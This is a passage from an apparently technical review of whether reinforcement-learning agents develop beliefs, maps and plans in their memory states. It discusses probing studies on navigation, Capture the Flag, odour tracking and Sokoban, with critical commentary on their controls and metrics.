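Kuo and colleagues used a more demanding test, which Mikulik and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020. They trained one network to convert memory states into exact beliefs and another to convert beliefs into memory states, and they checked whether the converted states led to the same return as the originals. A memory that only stores the history passes the first conversion but fails the second. In the Tiger task, for example, the histories "left" and "left, left, right" produce the same belief but are stored as different memory states, and no function can map one belief to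 both.

Their agents learned from families of related tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Agents that learned from reward alone could reach the best policy, but their memory states matched the exact beliefs less well than those of agents that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. Mikulik and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in slot-machine tasks. Kuo and colleagues think it probably occurs because different memory states can correspond to the same belief. Training on reward alone does little to merge these states, since keeping them separate doesn't reduce the reward if the actions are right.

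The difference affected behaviour in a task where the agent had to give up reward to get information. Nine of ten slot machines gave 1 point, and the other gave 5. An eleventh gave at most 1, but its reward identified the best machine. For example, 0.3 meant machine 3. Only the agents that learned to predict found the best policy. But prediction is an auxiliary objective, so their beliefs were not emergent in the sense used here.

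Networks that learn only to predict can encode beliefs very accurately. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict sequences generated by two processes that influenced each other. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. The tasks differ too much to compare this directly with Hennig and colleagues' scores of 0.61 and 0.67, but a higher score makes sense, because a network that has to predict every observation needs more of the belief than one that predicts only reward.

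*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds a control that would also be useful for studying agents. A probe might appear to find beliefs when the activations reflect only the last few symbols, so the paper compares ordinary sequences with altered ones that preserve only short-range correlations. If the activations held only a short-range approximation, probes would recover the full belief equally well from both. The paper concludes that the activations contain information about the belief beyond correlations between neighbouring symbols. These models, too, learned from prediction rather than reward.

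Some methods build beliefs into the agent explicitly instead of relying on them to emerge. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual memory state with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025) train separate networks for the two steps of the belief update, prediction and correction. They cite earlier work in which agents given a belief significantly outperformed agents that learned directly from the history, even those with recurrent networks or transformers. Training on reward alone may therefore fail to produce an estimate that would have helped the agent get more reward.

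### Capture the Flag and odour plumes

In complicated environments, nobody can compute the exact belief, so researchers probe for particular facts or quantities. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and each agent sees only what is in front of it. The agents won more often than strong human players.

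The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. They trained linear probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate episodes. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent trained against copies of itself.

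Probes at different stages of training showed that the agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about its teammate's situation. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, it was concentrated in one unit that was active only when the teammate had the flag.

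Jaderberg and colleagues describe these features as emerging "purely through RL-based training". Nobody labelled the features, but the agents also trained on two auxiliary objectives, predicting reward and learning to change parts of the image. The reward also carried a lot of information about the flags. Each agent had its own reward value for each of 13 events, including a teammate picking up the flag, and its memory received the latest reward as an input. The agent could therefore have learned that its teammate had the flag by remembering a distinctive reward. The screen also displayed the flags' status.

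The researchers compared the agent with an untrained network and with the self-play agent, but neither comparison shows how much a probe could have learned from the screen and recent rewards alone. The network can also achieve a high AUROC by ranking cases correctly, even if the probabilities it assigns are wrong. The results are good evidence that the memory state held estimates of many facts about the game, but weaker evidence that it held beliefs.

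The agents in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2023) received far less information. Like a flying insect, each had to find the source of a smell in shifting wind. Its only inputs were the odour concentration at its location and two numbers for the wind relative to its body. Odour travels in patches, so an agent heading towards the source often smells nothing. Each agent received a large reward for reaching the source, a small one for getting closer, and penalties for delay and for straying too far.

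Singh and colleagues trained 14 recurrent agents and analysed the best five. These agents' memory states, of 64 activations each, encoded four quantities that no single observation contains: the direction the agent was facing, the time since it last smelled the odour, a moving average of the concentration, and a moving average of how often it met a patch of odour. In linear fits, R² was between 0.86 and 0.92 for average concentration and between 0.51 and 0.71 for average encounter frequency.

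The higher score, for average concentration, is the less impressive of the two. That average covers only about a third of a second, so the latest observation may predict much of it. The researchers also chose the averaging length that gave the best fit. Many recurrent networks retain fading traces of recent inputs even without training, so the score should be compared with that of an untrained network. The score for the average of encounters is harder to explain this way because that average covers about two seconds.

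Singh and colleagues then tested whether the four quantities helped predict the agents' actions. A classifier that used only the current observation predicted these actions with 49% to 74% accuracy. Adding the four quantities raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points for every agent. The time since the last odour was always one of the two most useful inputs. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on the past. But the classifier used the quantities themselves, not the agents' activations, so the test does not show that the agents used the features the probes had found.

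Memory did help. The recurrent agents outperformed networks that received between 2 and 12 steps of past observations, especially when the wind kept changing.

Infotaxis, a well-known hand-designed method for the same problem, stores a probability for every possible location of the source and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Singh and colleagues' agents had no such map built in, and a timer, a compass and two moving averages explained much of their behaviour. The researchers note that other variables might explain the agents' decisions better.

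## Maps in the memory of navigating agents

Finding a point in an unfamiliar house is harder than tracking an odour, because the agent must get around walls that it may have to discover one by one. In research on navigation, a map is an encoding of where things are that helps an agent choose its route. It is a state representation because it describes the surroundings rather than the effects of actions.

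An agent trained in a single building can store the layout in its weights. Its weights contain nothing about the layout of a building it has never visited, so it has to build any map of that building in its memory state during its first visit.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues tried to rule out every explanation except memory. Their agent moves through scanned models of real buildings towards a point at a given distance and direction. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

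The agent is "blind" because it has no camera or touch sensor and senses only its own motion. The simulator adds up these movements, so the network receives the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point at every step, along with the goal's coordinates. These inputs determine the distance and direction to the goal, but give no information about what lies in between.

Stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal earns a reward of 2.5. Every other step earns

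r = (reduction in distance to the goal) − 0.001

where the distance is the length of the shortest walkable route. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, and the only door is in the opposite direction. A step of 25 centimetres towards the wall earns −0.251, and a step of the same length towards the door earns 0.249. The simulator needs the true floor plan to compute this, so the reward carries information about walls, much as Allchin's bonus carried information about the hidden variable. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, so it cannot use it to detect walls in a new building.

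The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned interiors. In 1,008 test episodes in 18 others, it reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Path efficiency also takes the length of the route into account:

efficiency = average of S × d / max(d, l)

S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, d is the length of the shortest route, and l is the length of the agent's own route. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.625. The blind agent averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, had a similar success rate but averaged 83.0%.

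The researchers compared the blind agent with a simple rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. Even when an oracle chose the better direction at every wall, this rule had an efficiency of only 46%. The blind agent also spends most of its time close to walls, but it evidently does more than follow them.

To follow a wall, the agent has to detect when it hits one. It can infer this when it tries to step forward and its position hardly changes. A linear probe on the memory state detected collisions with 98% accuracy, and a probe limited to 10 of the 3,072 activations still reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing, but if one outcome is much more common than the other, always predicting that outcome would score well above 50%. A plot of the ten activations is more convincing, as it shows four separate clusters,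 one for collisions, one for successful forward steps and two for turns.

The researchers then tested how far back the agent's memory mattered. At each step, they cleared the memory state and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept rising until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 metres on average.

Cutting the memory short puts the network in an unusual situation, as if the agent had started its episode halfway through. The researchers therefore also trained agents whose memory was limited from the start of training. These agents did better than the one with a shortened memory, but they did not match the agent with unlimited memory, even with 256 steps of memory, the longest limit the team could train.

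### The memory transplant

An agent can have a long memory that doesn't contain a map. For example, it might remember only which directions it has already tried. The researchers gave the agent's memory to a second agent to test whether it would help with a new journey.

The first agent walks from the start to the goal. The second agent has to get from the same start to the same goal, but it begins with the first agent's final memory state instead of an empty one. It has the same architecture and senses, and it trains separately to use the memory it receives. No training signal passes back to the first agent, so training doesn't reward the first agent for storing anything for the second one's benefit. All tests use buildings that neither agent visited in training.

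In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, the researchers moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and gave the second agent that network's memory state.

| Agent | Memory at the start | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Empty | 62.9% |
| Second agent | Empty | About 72% |
| Second agent | From an untrained network | About 72% |
| Second agent | From the trained first agent | 85.0% |

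Comparing 62.9% with 85.0% overstates the value of the memory, because a second agent with an empty memory already does better than the first. One reason is that the second round leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, each of which counted as zero. Without them, the first agent's score rises to about 66%. The second agent also starts out facing the way the first one faced on arrival, which may be a useful hint. The 13-point difference from the controls is a fair estimate of what the memory contributes.

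That is still a large effect, and the untrained network's memory contributed nothing measurable. The useful record of the journey therefore came from training, not simply from passing the journey through a recurrent network.

Most of the improvement seems to come from leaving out detours. The researchers marked loops by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The loops averaged 8.2 metres. On their measure of how thoroughly the second agent removed such loops, the trained memory scored 0.52 and the controls scored 0.21 and 0.23.

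The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never walked on, but it stayed close to the first agent's route. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's route was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first one's, only slightly more than one step. When the second agent had to walk back from the goal to the start, the average was 0.55 metres.

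A record far simpler than a floor plan could explain much of this. If the memory held only the first agent's route with the loops removed, the second agent could follow it in either direction and smooth out the corners. The return journey was in fact as efficient as the outward one, within the margin of error. The transplant shows that the memory holds spatial information the second agent can use, but not whether that information extends beyond the route.

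### Decoding a floor plan

For this reason, Wijmans and colleagues also tried to draw the floor plan from the memory state. They trained a separate network to mark which cells of a 96 × 96 grid the agent could walk on, for cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The score is the overlap between the decoded and the true floor area:

overlap = cells in both areas / cells in either area

The overlap averaged 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. If the two areas are equal in size, about half of each lies inside the other in the first case and about 22% in the second.

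Unlike a linear probe, this decoder has two ordinary layers followed by a series of convolutional ones, and it learns what houses usually look like. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers accept that such predictions depend on the decoder's general knowledge of buildings as well as the agent's memory.

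The untrained network is an important control because the decoder can learn about houses equally well with either network. The 20-point difference must therefore come from what training put into the memory. But the memory might contain only the places where the agent walked and bumped into things, in which case the decoder would be inferring the floor plan from the path. A decoder given the path itself would show how much of the map can be inferred from it.

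The memory preserves much of the path. A nonlinear decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder that received memory states from unrelated journeys. The first decoder's estimates were worse for positions on detours, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours. This fits because training on reward tends to preserve only what affects later choices, and a dead end matters little once the agent has left it for good.

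However, part of the difference may come from the measure, which divides the error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. A detour brings the agent back to roughly where it started, so this distance tends to be small, and the same error in metres becomes a larger relative error. The transplant independently supports the researchers' conclusion, because the second agent rarely repeated the first one's loops.

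### Agents with depth cameras

The researchers repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. This agent received all the information the blind one did and more, but the results were mixed:

| Agent | Measure | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
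| Depth camera | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The blind and sighted agents were in different buildings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the sighted agent, the untrained memory scores better on one measure and the trained memory scores better on the other.

The two measures can disagree because a decoder can achieve a fairly high overlap without any information about the layout. If 43% of the cells near the path are walkable, a decoder that marks every cell as walkable has an overlap of 43% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, because it gets all the walkable cells right and all the others wrong. The untrained memory's scores are close to these. Balanced accuracy is therefore probably the better guide, and by that measure the trained memory contains a little information about the layout.

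Wijmans and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the evidence isn't convincing either way. They also point out that a sighted agent might remember a sparser map, such as which places connect to which, and rely on its camera for the details. A decoder that draws floor plans could miss such a map. The memory transplant can't settle the question, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a second agent little to improve on.

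### Position in ForageWorld

A more serious negative result comes from an agent that would have benefited from representing its position. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, introduced ForageWorld, a survival game based on Craftax. The agent must find cows to eat and lakes to drink from while avoiding predators. Cows become scarce where it has eaten, so it must move on and come back later. The arena has 96 × 96 cells and is different in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it, about 1% of the total.

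The reward depends on the agent's health, food, drink and energy. The agent receives 0.5 at each step if all four are above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. The reward formula does not include position, and the network does not receive the agent's coordinates.

In the main experiments, the agents also had an auxiliary objective of predicting their position relative to the starting point. The training penalised the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Linear decoders could then predict the agents' positions from the memory state with above-chance accuracy, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

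Simmons-Edler and colleagues used an auxiliary objective to train their network to encode position, so this encoding was not emergent in the sense used here, although the paper presents the agents' spatial abilities as emergent. When they removed the objective, decoding of position fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to the agents' inability to encode their position from reward alone.

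This makes ForageWorld a stronger counterexample than the sighted agent, whose camera may make a map unnecessary. In large ForageWorld arenas, an encoding of position was apparently useful, but 3 billion steps of training on reward did not produce one that a linear decoder could detect.

It might have produced one in another form. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how much the choice of decoder can matter. It used probes to reconstruct grid-shaped environments from the activations of a language model agent. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, and a linear probe only 39.1%. That agent had not learned to navigate from reward alone, so the result is weak evidence of what reward produces, but a similar gap between probes could exist in ForageWorld.

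The agents moved around in much the same way with or without the auxiliary objective. Without it, they may have had a kind of spatial memory that the decoders did not detect, or their pattern of movement may not have required spatial memory.

The blind agents had several advantages that could explain the difference. They received their coordinates at every step, so they only had to remember what they had found at each position. A ForageWorld agent would have to work out its position by adding up its own moves, often over thousands of steps. The blind agents' reward also changed with every step towards or away from the goal, whereas a ForageWorld agent that lost its way might lose no reward until it ran short of food much later. The decoder for the blind agents' maps was also nonlinear.

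*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in robotics. A conventional mapping system explicitly converts past views into a single frame of reference. A robot that learns everything from reward has to learn this conversion, and the paper describes efficient spatial mapping as a remaining challenge for such robots. The simulator had already done most of the conversion for the blind agents.

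### Grid-cell-like units

In the brains of rats and other mammals, grid cells are active at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In earlier work, published in 2018, Banino and colleagues reported that similar units had formed in a recurrent network trained explicitly to predict its location from its speed and the direction it was facing, a task known as path integration. They then gave the resulting representation to a navigation agent, and it helped the agent find its way.

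Position was the training target, so the information about position was not emergent, although the hexagonal pattern, which was not a target, might be. This work therefore resembles ForageWorld with the auxiliary objective more than it resembles the blind agents.

Researchers also dispute how naturally the pattern arises. Banino and colleagues obtained it only with dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports reproducing the result only when the network learned from small batches of 10 examples. With larger batches, far fewer grid-like units appeared.

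The same review describes a much larger test from 2022, in which Schaeffer and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on similar tasks. Most of the networks formed no grid cells. Grid cells appeared only with particular settings and a training method that used a difference of Gaussians, a curve with a central peak and a dip around it. If this finding is right, the researchers' choices partly built in the grid cells, and finding them is weak evidence that tracking position leads to grid cells.

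Grid-like units may not indicate spatial knowledge. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) reproduced them in navigation networks with suitable settings, but also found grid-like behaviour in networks for non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that the grid is an effective code for many purposes, though it could equally mean that the pattern is easy to find.

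More recent work supports the original idea more than the original network. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews this literature and repeats the concern that Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. But it also describes later networks that form proper groups of hexagonal grid cells when they learn to track position under additional requirements, such as using an efficient code.

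The path-integration networks were all trained to track position, so the dispute is about the form in which they encode it. Showing that the blind agents had a map does not require finding grid cells, and Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their agents have any.

### Landmarks and shortcuts in a fixed maze

To navigate, an agent must know the layout of its environment and notice when it changes. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in agents whose only reward was 1 for reaching an invisible target. The maze was always the same except for a shortcut, which was open in a fixed share of episodes. When the shortcut was closed, a pink wall filled the gap. All the other walls were white. The agent had 12 lines of sight and received the colour and distance of the nearest wall along each one.

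The researchers used heatmaps rather than probes. For each of the 64 units in the recurrent layer, they drew a heatmap of how active the unit was in each part of the maze. Smooth heatmaps, which indicate that a unit responds consistently to location, developed early, as the agents mastered the long route. The heatmaps then stopped improving, while the agents kept getting better at using the shortcut.

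Average sensitivity to the pink wall, by contrast, fell early in training and later recovered. A unit's sensitivity score was the difference between its heatmaps in episodes with the shortcut closed and episodes with it open. At first, agents that saw the wall more often had higher scores. By the end, scores were higher in agents that had seen it less often but had more practice with the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark strengthens its encoding more than merely seeing it does, as we would expect if reward selects features.

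But changes in behaviour could explain some of this. Once an agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, it faces different directions in the two kinds of episode, even in the same place. A unit that responds to the agent's heading would then have two different heatmaps and a high landmark score, whether or not it encodes the wall.

The researchers handled this problem more carefully in another part of the study, where they compared the layer's activations on the way to the shortcut with those on the way to the long route. The two became easier to tell apart during training, as if the network encoded the route the agent intended to take. To check whether changing behaviour alone explained this, they made every network follow the same recorded actions from one agent, and the separation still increased with training.

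This shows that the networks themselves had changed. But the network did not choose the recorded route, so its activations in that test could not have reflected its intention. They could have reflected the agent's past positions and current heading, which also differ between the two routes.

### When an easier solution is available

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the blind agents formed maps because they had no easier way to succeed. Sighted agents can often look for an opening and walk through it, so remembering the whole building would add little to their reward.

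In one experiment, a blind agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned nearly the shortest route to every goal, with an efficiency of 99%. It no longer followed walls, and it never succeeded in a new building. The agent had evidently memorised the building in its weights, which was easier than learning how to explore. The experiment shows that an agent can learn an easier solution instead of a more general one, but it did not test whether the agent's memory state held a map.

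*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) provides related evidence from sighted agents that searched for an invisible reward in a maze with uniform walls. A pretrained network reduced each camera image to 16 numbers. Only about 2.5% of these were active at any time in the sparse condition, while the dense condition had no such restriction.

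The researchers also compared two kinds of memory. One was an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that learns what to store. The other was a set of chains that they wired by hand, in which each input starts a signal that moves along by one unit per step. The success rates show that neither memory was better in general:

| Visual input | Hand-wired chains | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.86 | 0.56 |
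| Dense | 0.71 | 0.93 |

With sparse input and hand-wired chains, many units came to respond mainly in particular places, like the place cells of the brain. In the LSTM with dense input, the units showed no such responses. Lin and colleagues think this agent could find the goal more directly by sight, which would agree with the conjecture. But the two agents differed in both input and memory, so either could explain the result. Position might also have been spread across many LSTM units, in which case a linear probe could have found it even though no single unit responded to one place.

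The spatial units affected behaviour. In the layer just after the memory, the researchers scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units that carried the most information about location. The average journey lengthened from 1,065 frames to 2,794, although the success rate fell by only about 5%. Doing the same to the 32 units with the least spatial information made no difference. A comparison with equally active but less spatial units would have been more informative, since the spatial units may simply have had more influence on the output.

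The LSTM's poor result with sparse input suggests a limit to the conjecture. Removing detailed vision may have removed the easy solution, but the network's success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.56, so it did not find an equally reliable one. Similarly, ForageWorld's agents did worse without an encoding of position but still did not learn one. Removing easier solutions may encourage a network to form a map, but the network must also be able to learn one from the reward it gets.

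A memory can also hold spatial information without being a map. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone had to avoid up to ten other aircraft. Linear probes on its memory state recovered its current position with a decodability score of 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest aircraft with a score of 0.72. The scores for the same quantities 30 steps earlier were lower, between 0.55 and 0.64. The memory is a fading record of recent events, which is much less than a map. The drone may not need more, because an aircraft that was close 30 steps ago has probably moved.

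## Plans in agents trained without a model

A map encodes where things are, whereas a plan encodes what an agent might do. A model-free agent might learn to plan, but checking this takes a definition of planning that does not require a built-in model. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
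2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which actions it takes.

The second condition excludes agents that are merely predictable. If an agent always walks to the nearest door, a probe might read the agent's next ten moves from its activations, even though the agent never considered where else it could go. The third condition excludes agents that work out a good plan but don't use it to choose their actions.

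### Sokoban and its agent

In Sokoban, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 board with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent gets 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Pushing a box onto a target can therefore earn 1 point immediately but make it impossible to get the 10 points for finishing.

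The agent is model-free and uses a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. Each layer updates a square's activations from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board, and also receives a summary of the whole board. Bush and colleagues trained their copy with an actor-critic method for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, and it solved 97.3% of unfamiliar levels.

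The agent's behaviour already suggested planning. If researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solves more levels, even though the board has not changed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that such an agent's solve rate improves by 4.7% when it receives the first observation ten times. But extra computation could help an agent in ways other than planning, so the researchers had to look inside the network.

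### Reading the plan

For every square on the board, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers are known only once the episode is over.

The smaller probes, with 160 weights, used only the activations for the square in question. The larger ones used the 3 × 3 patch around it and had 1,440 weights. The researchers trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw observation, which gives the contents of each square. Averaging the F1 scores for the five answers gives these macro F1 scores, with the range across the three layers:

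| Question | Squares the probe uses | Network's activations | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The larger patch improves the baseline a great deal but the network's probes only a little, so the network keeps most of its information about a square at that square. The single-square baseline is weak, however, because its input is only the raw contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, while the network's activations there can depend on the entire board. The gap between the baseline and the network's probes shows that the network has brought information from distant squares to that square, but not how.

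A plan could also take the form of a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". To test for this, the researchers trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation, despite having 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The agent apparently stores its plan as directions attached to places, without recording when it will follow each one.

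### One board, from first route to revised route

If we draw the probes' outputs as arrows on the board after each round of computation, we can watch a plan develop. Some chains of arrows grow forwards from boxes, and others grow backwards from targets. Several can grow in the same round. On one board, a chain from the bottom-right box lengthened until it joined one extending back from the top-right target.

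On another board, the first route was a mistake:

1. After the first round, the arrows led the upper-left box down into a corridor and then right, to the central target. This was a short route.
2. The route could not work. To push the box right along the corridor, the agent would have had to stand to the left of it, and the box itself would have blocked the way there. It would also have cut the agent off from another box and its target.
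3. In the following rounds, the arrows through the corridor disappeared, and a longer route to a target took their place. The whole revision happened within six rounds, the time the agent needs for two moves.

Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They also show boards where the arrows first led two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The researchers selected these examples from levels they designed for the purpose, so the examples do not show how often the agent corrects itself.

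The evidence from making the agent wait is more systematic. When the agent was forced to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. The researchers also built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor and a box right beside it. Pushing the box onto that target earns a point but seals off another box and target at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. It needed two waiting steps to reach that rate when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

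We would expect a longer delay in a longer corridor if the agent has to build its plan backward from the far end before the plan can affect the first move. But any other computation that passes information from square to square would also take longer. The delay is therefore good evidence that the agent works out its answer gradually, but weaker evidence that it compares alternatives.

The researchers also changed boards in the middle of a game, which never happened in training. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five of the examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the arrows moved to it in three examples and stayed on the old route in two. They suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

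### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. They also altered the activations of the first square on the long route by adding the direction for the appropriate move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar size.

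| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, presumably because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied greatly from one direction to another. The probe's directions still did much better on average, and in the third layer they had a large effect on the box's path, while random ones had almost none.

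A second experiment better answers the worry about disturbance, because the intervention had to improve the agent's play. Damage to a network may well make the agent take a detour, but is unlikely to make it solve a harder puzzle. The researchers took 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, none of which it could solve without waiting. They added a single arrow to its plan, such as one for stepping into the corridor. When they intervened at suitable layers and strengths, the agent solved levels it had always failed.

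In the second layer, an arrow for the agent's own path was highly effective, but an arrow for the box worked no better than a random direction. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the path arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at or just after the second layer, so a conflict introduced in the third layer comes too late to be detected.

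The agent began to benefit from waiting early in training, as the probe scores rose. Many abilities improve at that stage, so this timing would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

### How the weights extend a plan

Probes can locate a plan without showing how the network builds it. To find out how, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of another agent of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square of the board.

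An inspection of all 96 channels found 59 that store future moves, called path channels. Twenty are for boxes, 10 are for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different moves for the same square if they will happen at different times.

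The researchers then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

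Editing the path channels for boxes made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. When the edits targeted the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The weights between path channels show how a plan grows. Number the squares in a row from left to right, and let R(x) be the activation of a "box right" channel at square x. In simplified form, one update is

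R′(x) = f(aR(x − 1) + bR(x + 1) + e(x))

Here f keeps the result within a fixed range, and a and b are positive weights. The term with a extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square x − 1 lands on x, where the agent can push it right again. The term with b extends a path backwards, because a box that has to leave x + 1 could have arrived there from x. The last term, e(x), depends on the board's contents, starting paths at boxes and targets and stopping them at obstacles.

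Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. At first, R is active only at square 1, because of the box, and at square 6, because of the target. One update activates R at squares 2 and 5, and the next activates it at 3 and 4, which completes the path. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken five updates.

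The weights a and b encode the fact that a push to the right in Sokoban moves a box one square to the right. The other directions have their own shifts, and further weights handle turns, for example by linking a push to the right with a push down from the next square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe these weights as part of a transition model, although training did not require the network to predict the next position.

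### How the network backtracks

The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path normally continues in a straight line for as long as it can. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions also inhibit each other, and the most active one suppresses the rest. On a 20 × 20 board with a dead end, these features first led the network astray and then corrected it:

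1. A path grew backwards from the target and reached a junction, where it could go straight on or turn.
2. The larger weights made the straight option more active, and it suppressed the turn.
3. The straight branch ran into a wall, turned, and then ran into a second wall.
4. At the second wall, the activation of the path channel became strongly negative. The weights that extend positive activations extend negative ones too, so the negative activation spread back along the branch towards the junction.
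5. This weakened the straight option at the junction, and the turn became active. The new branch then met the path that had grown forwards from the box.

The researchers tested this account by forcing the activations at the second wall to be positive. The dead end no longer weakened the branch, and the network produced a path that ran through the wall. They then collected moments from 512 levels when a planned move suddenly faded next to a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. A lower rate is to be expected in the short-term channels, where negative activations also help the network choose between directions.

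The same mechanism explains why the agent usually chooses short routes. A shorter path tends to be complete first, and it then suppresses the alternatives. The agent does not seem to compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this with two routes of 13 and 7 squares. When they edited the agent's memory so that each path lacked only its last two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

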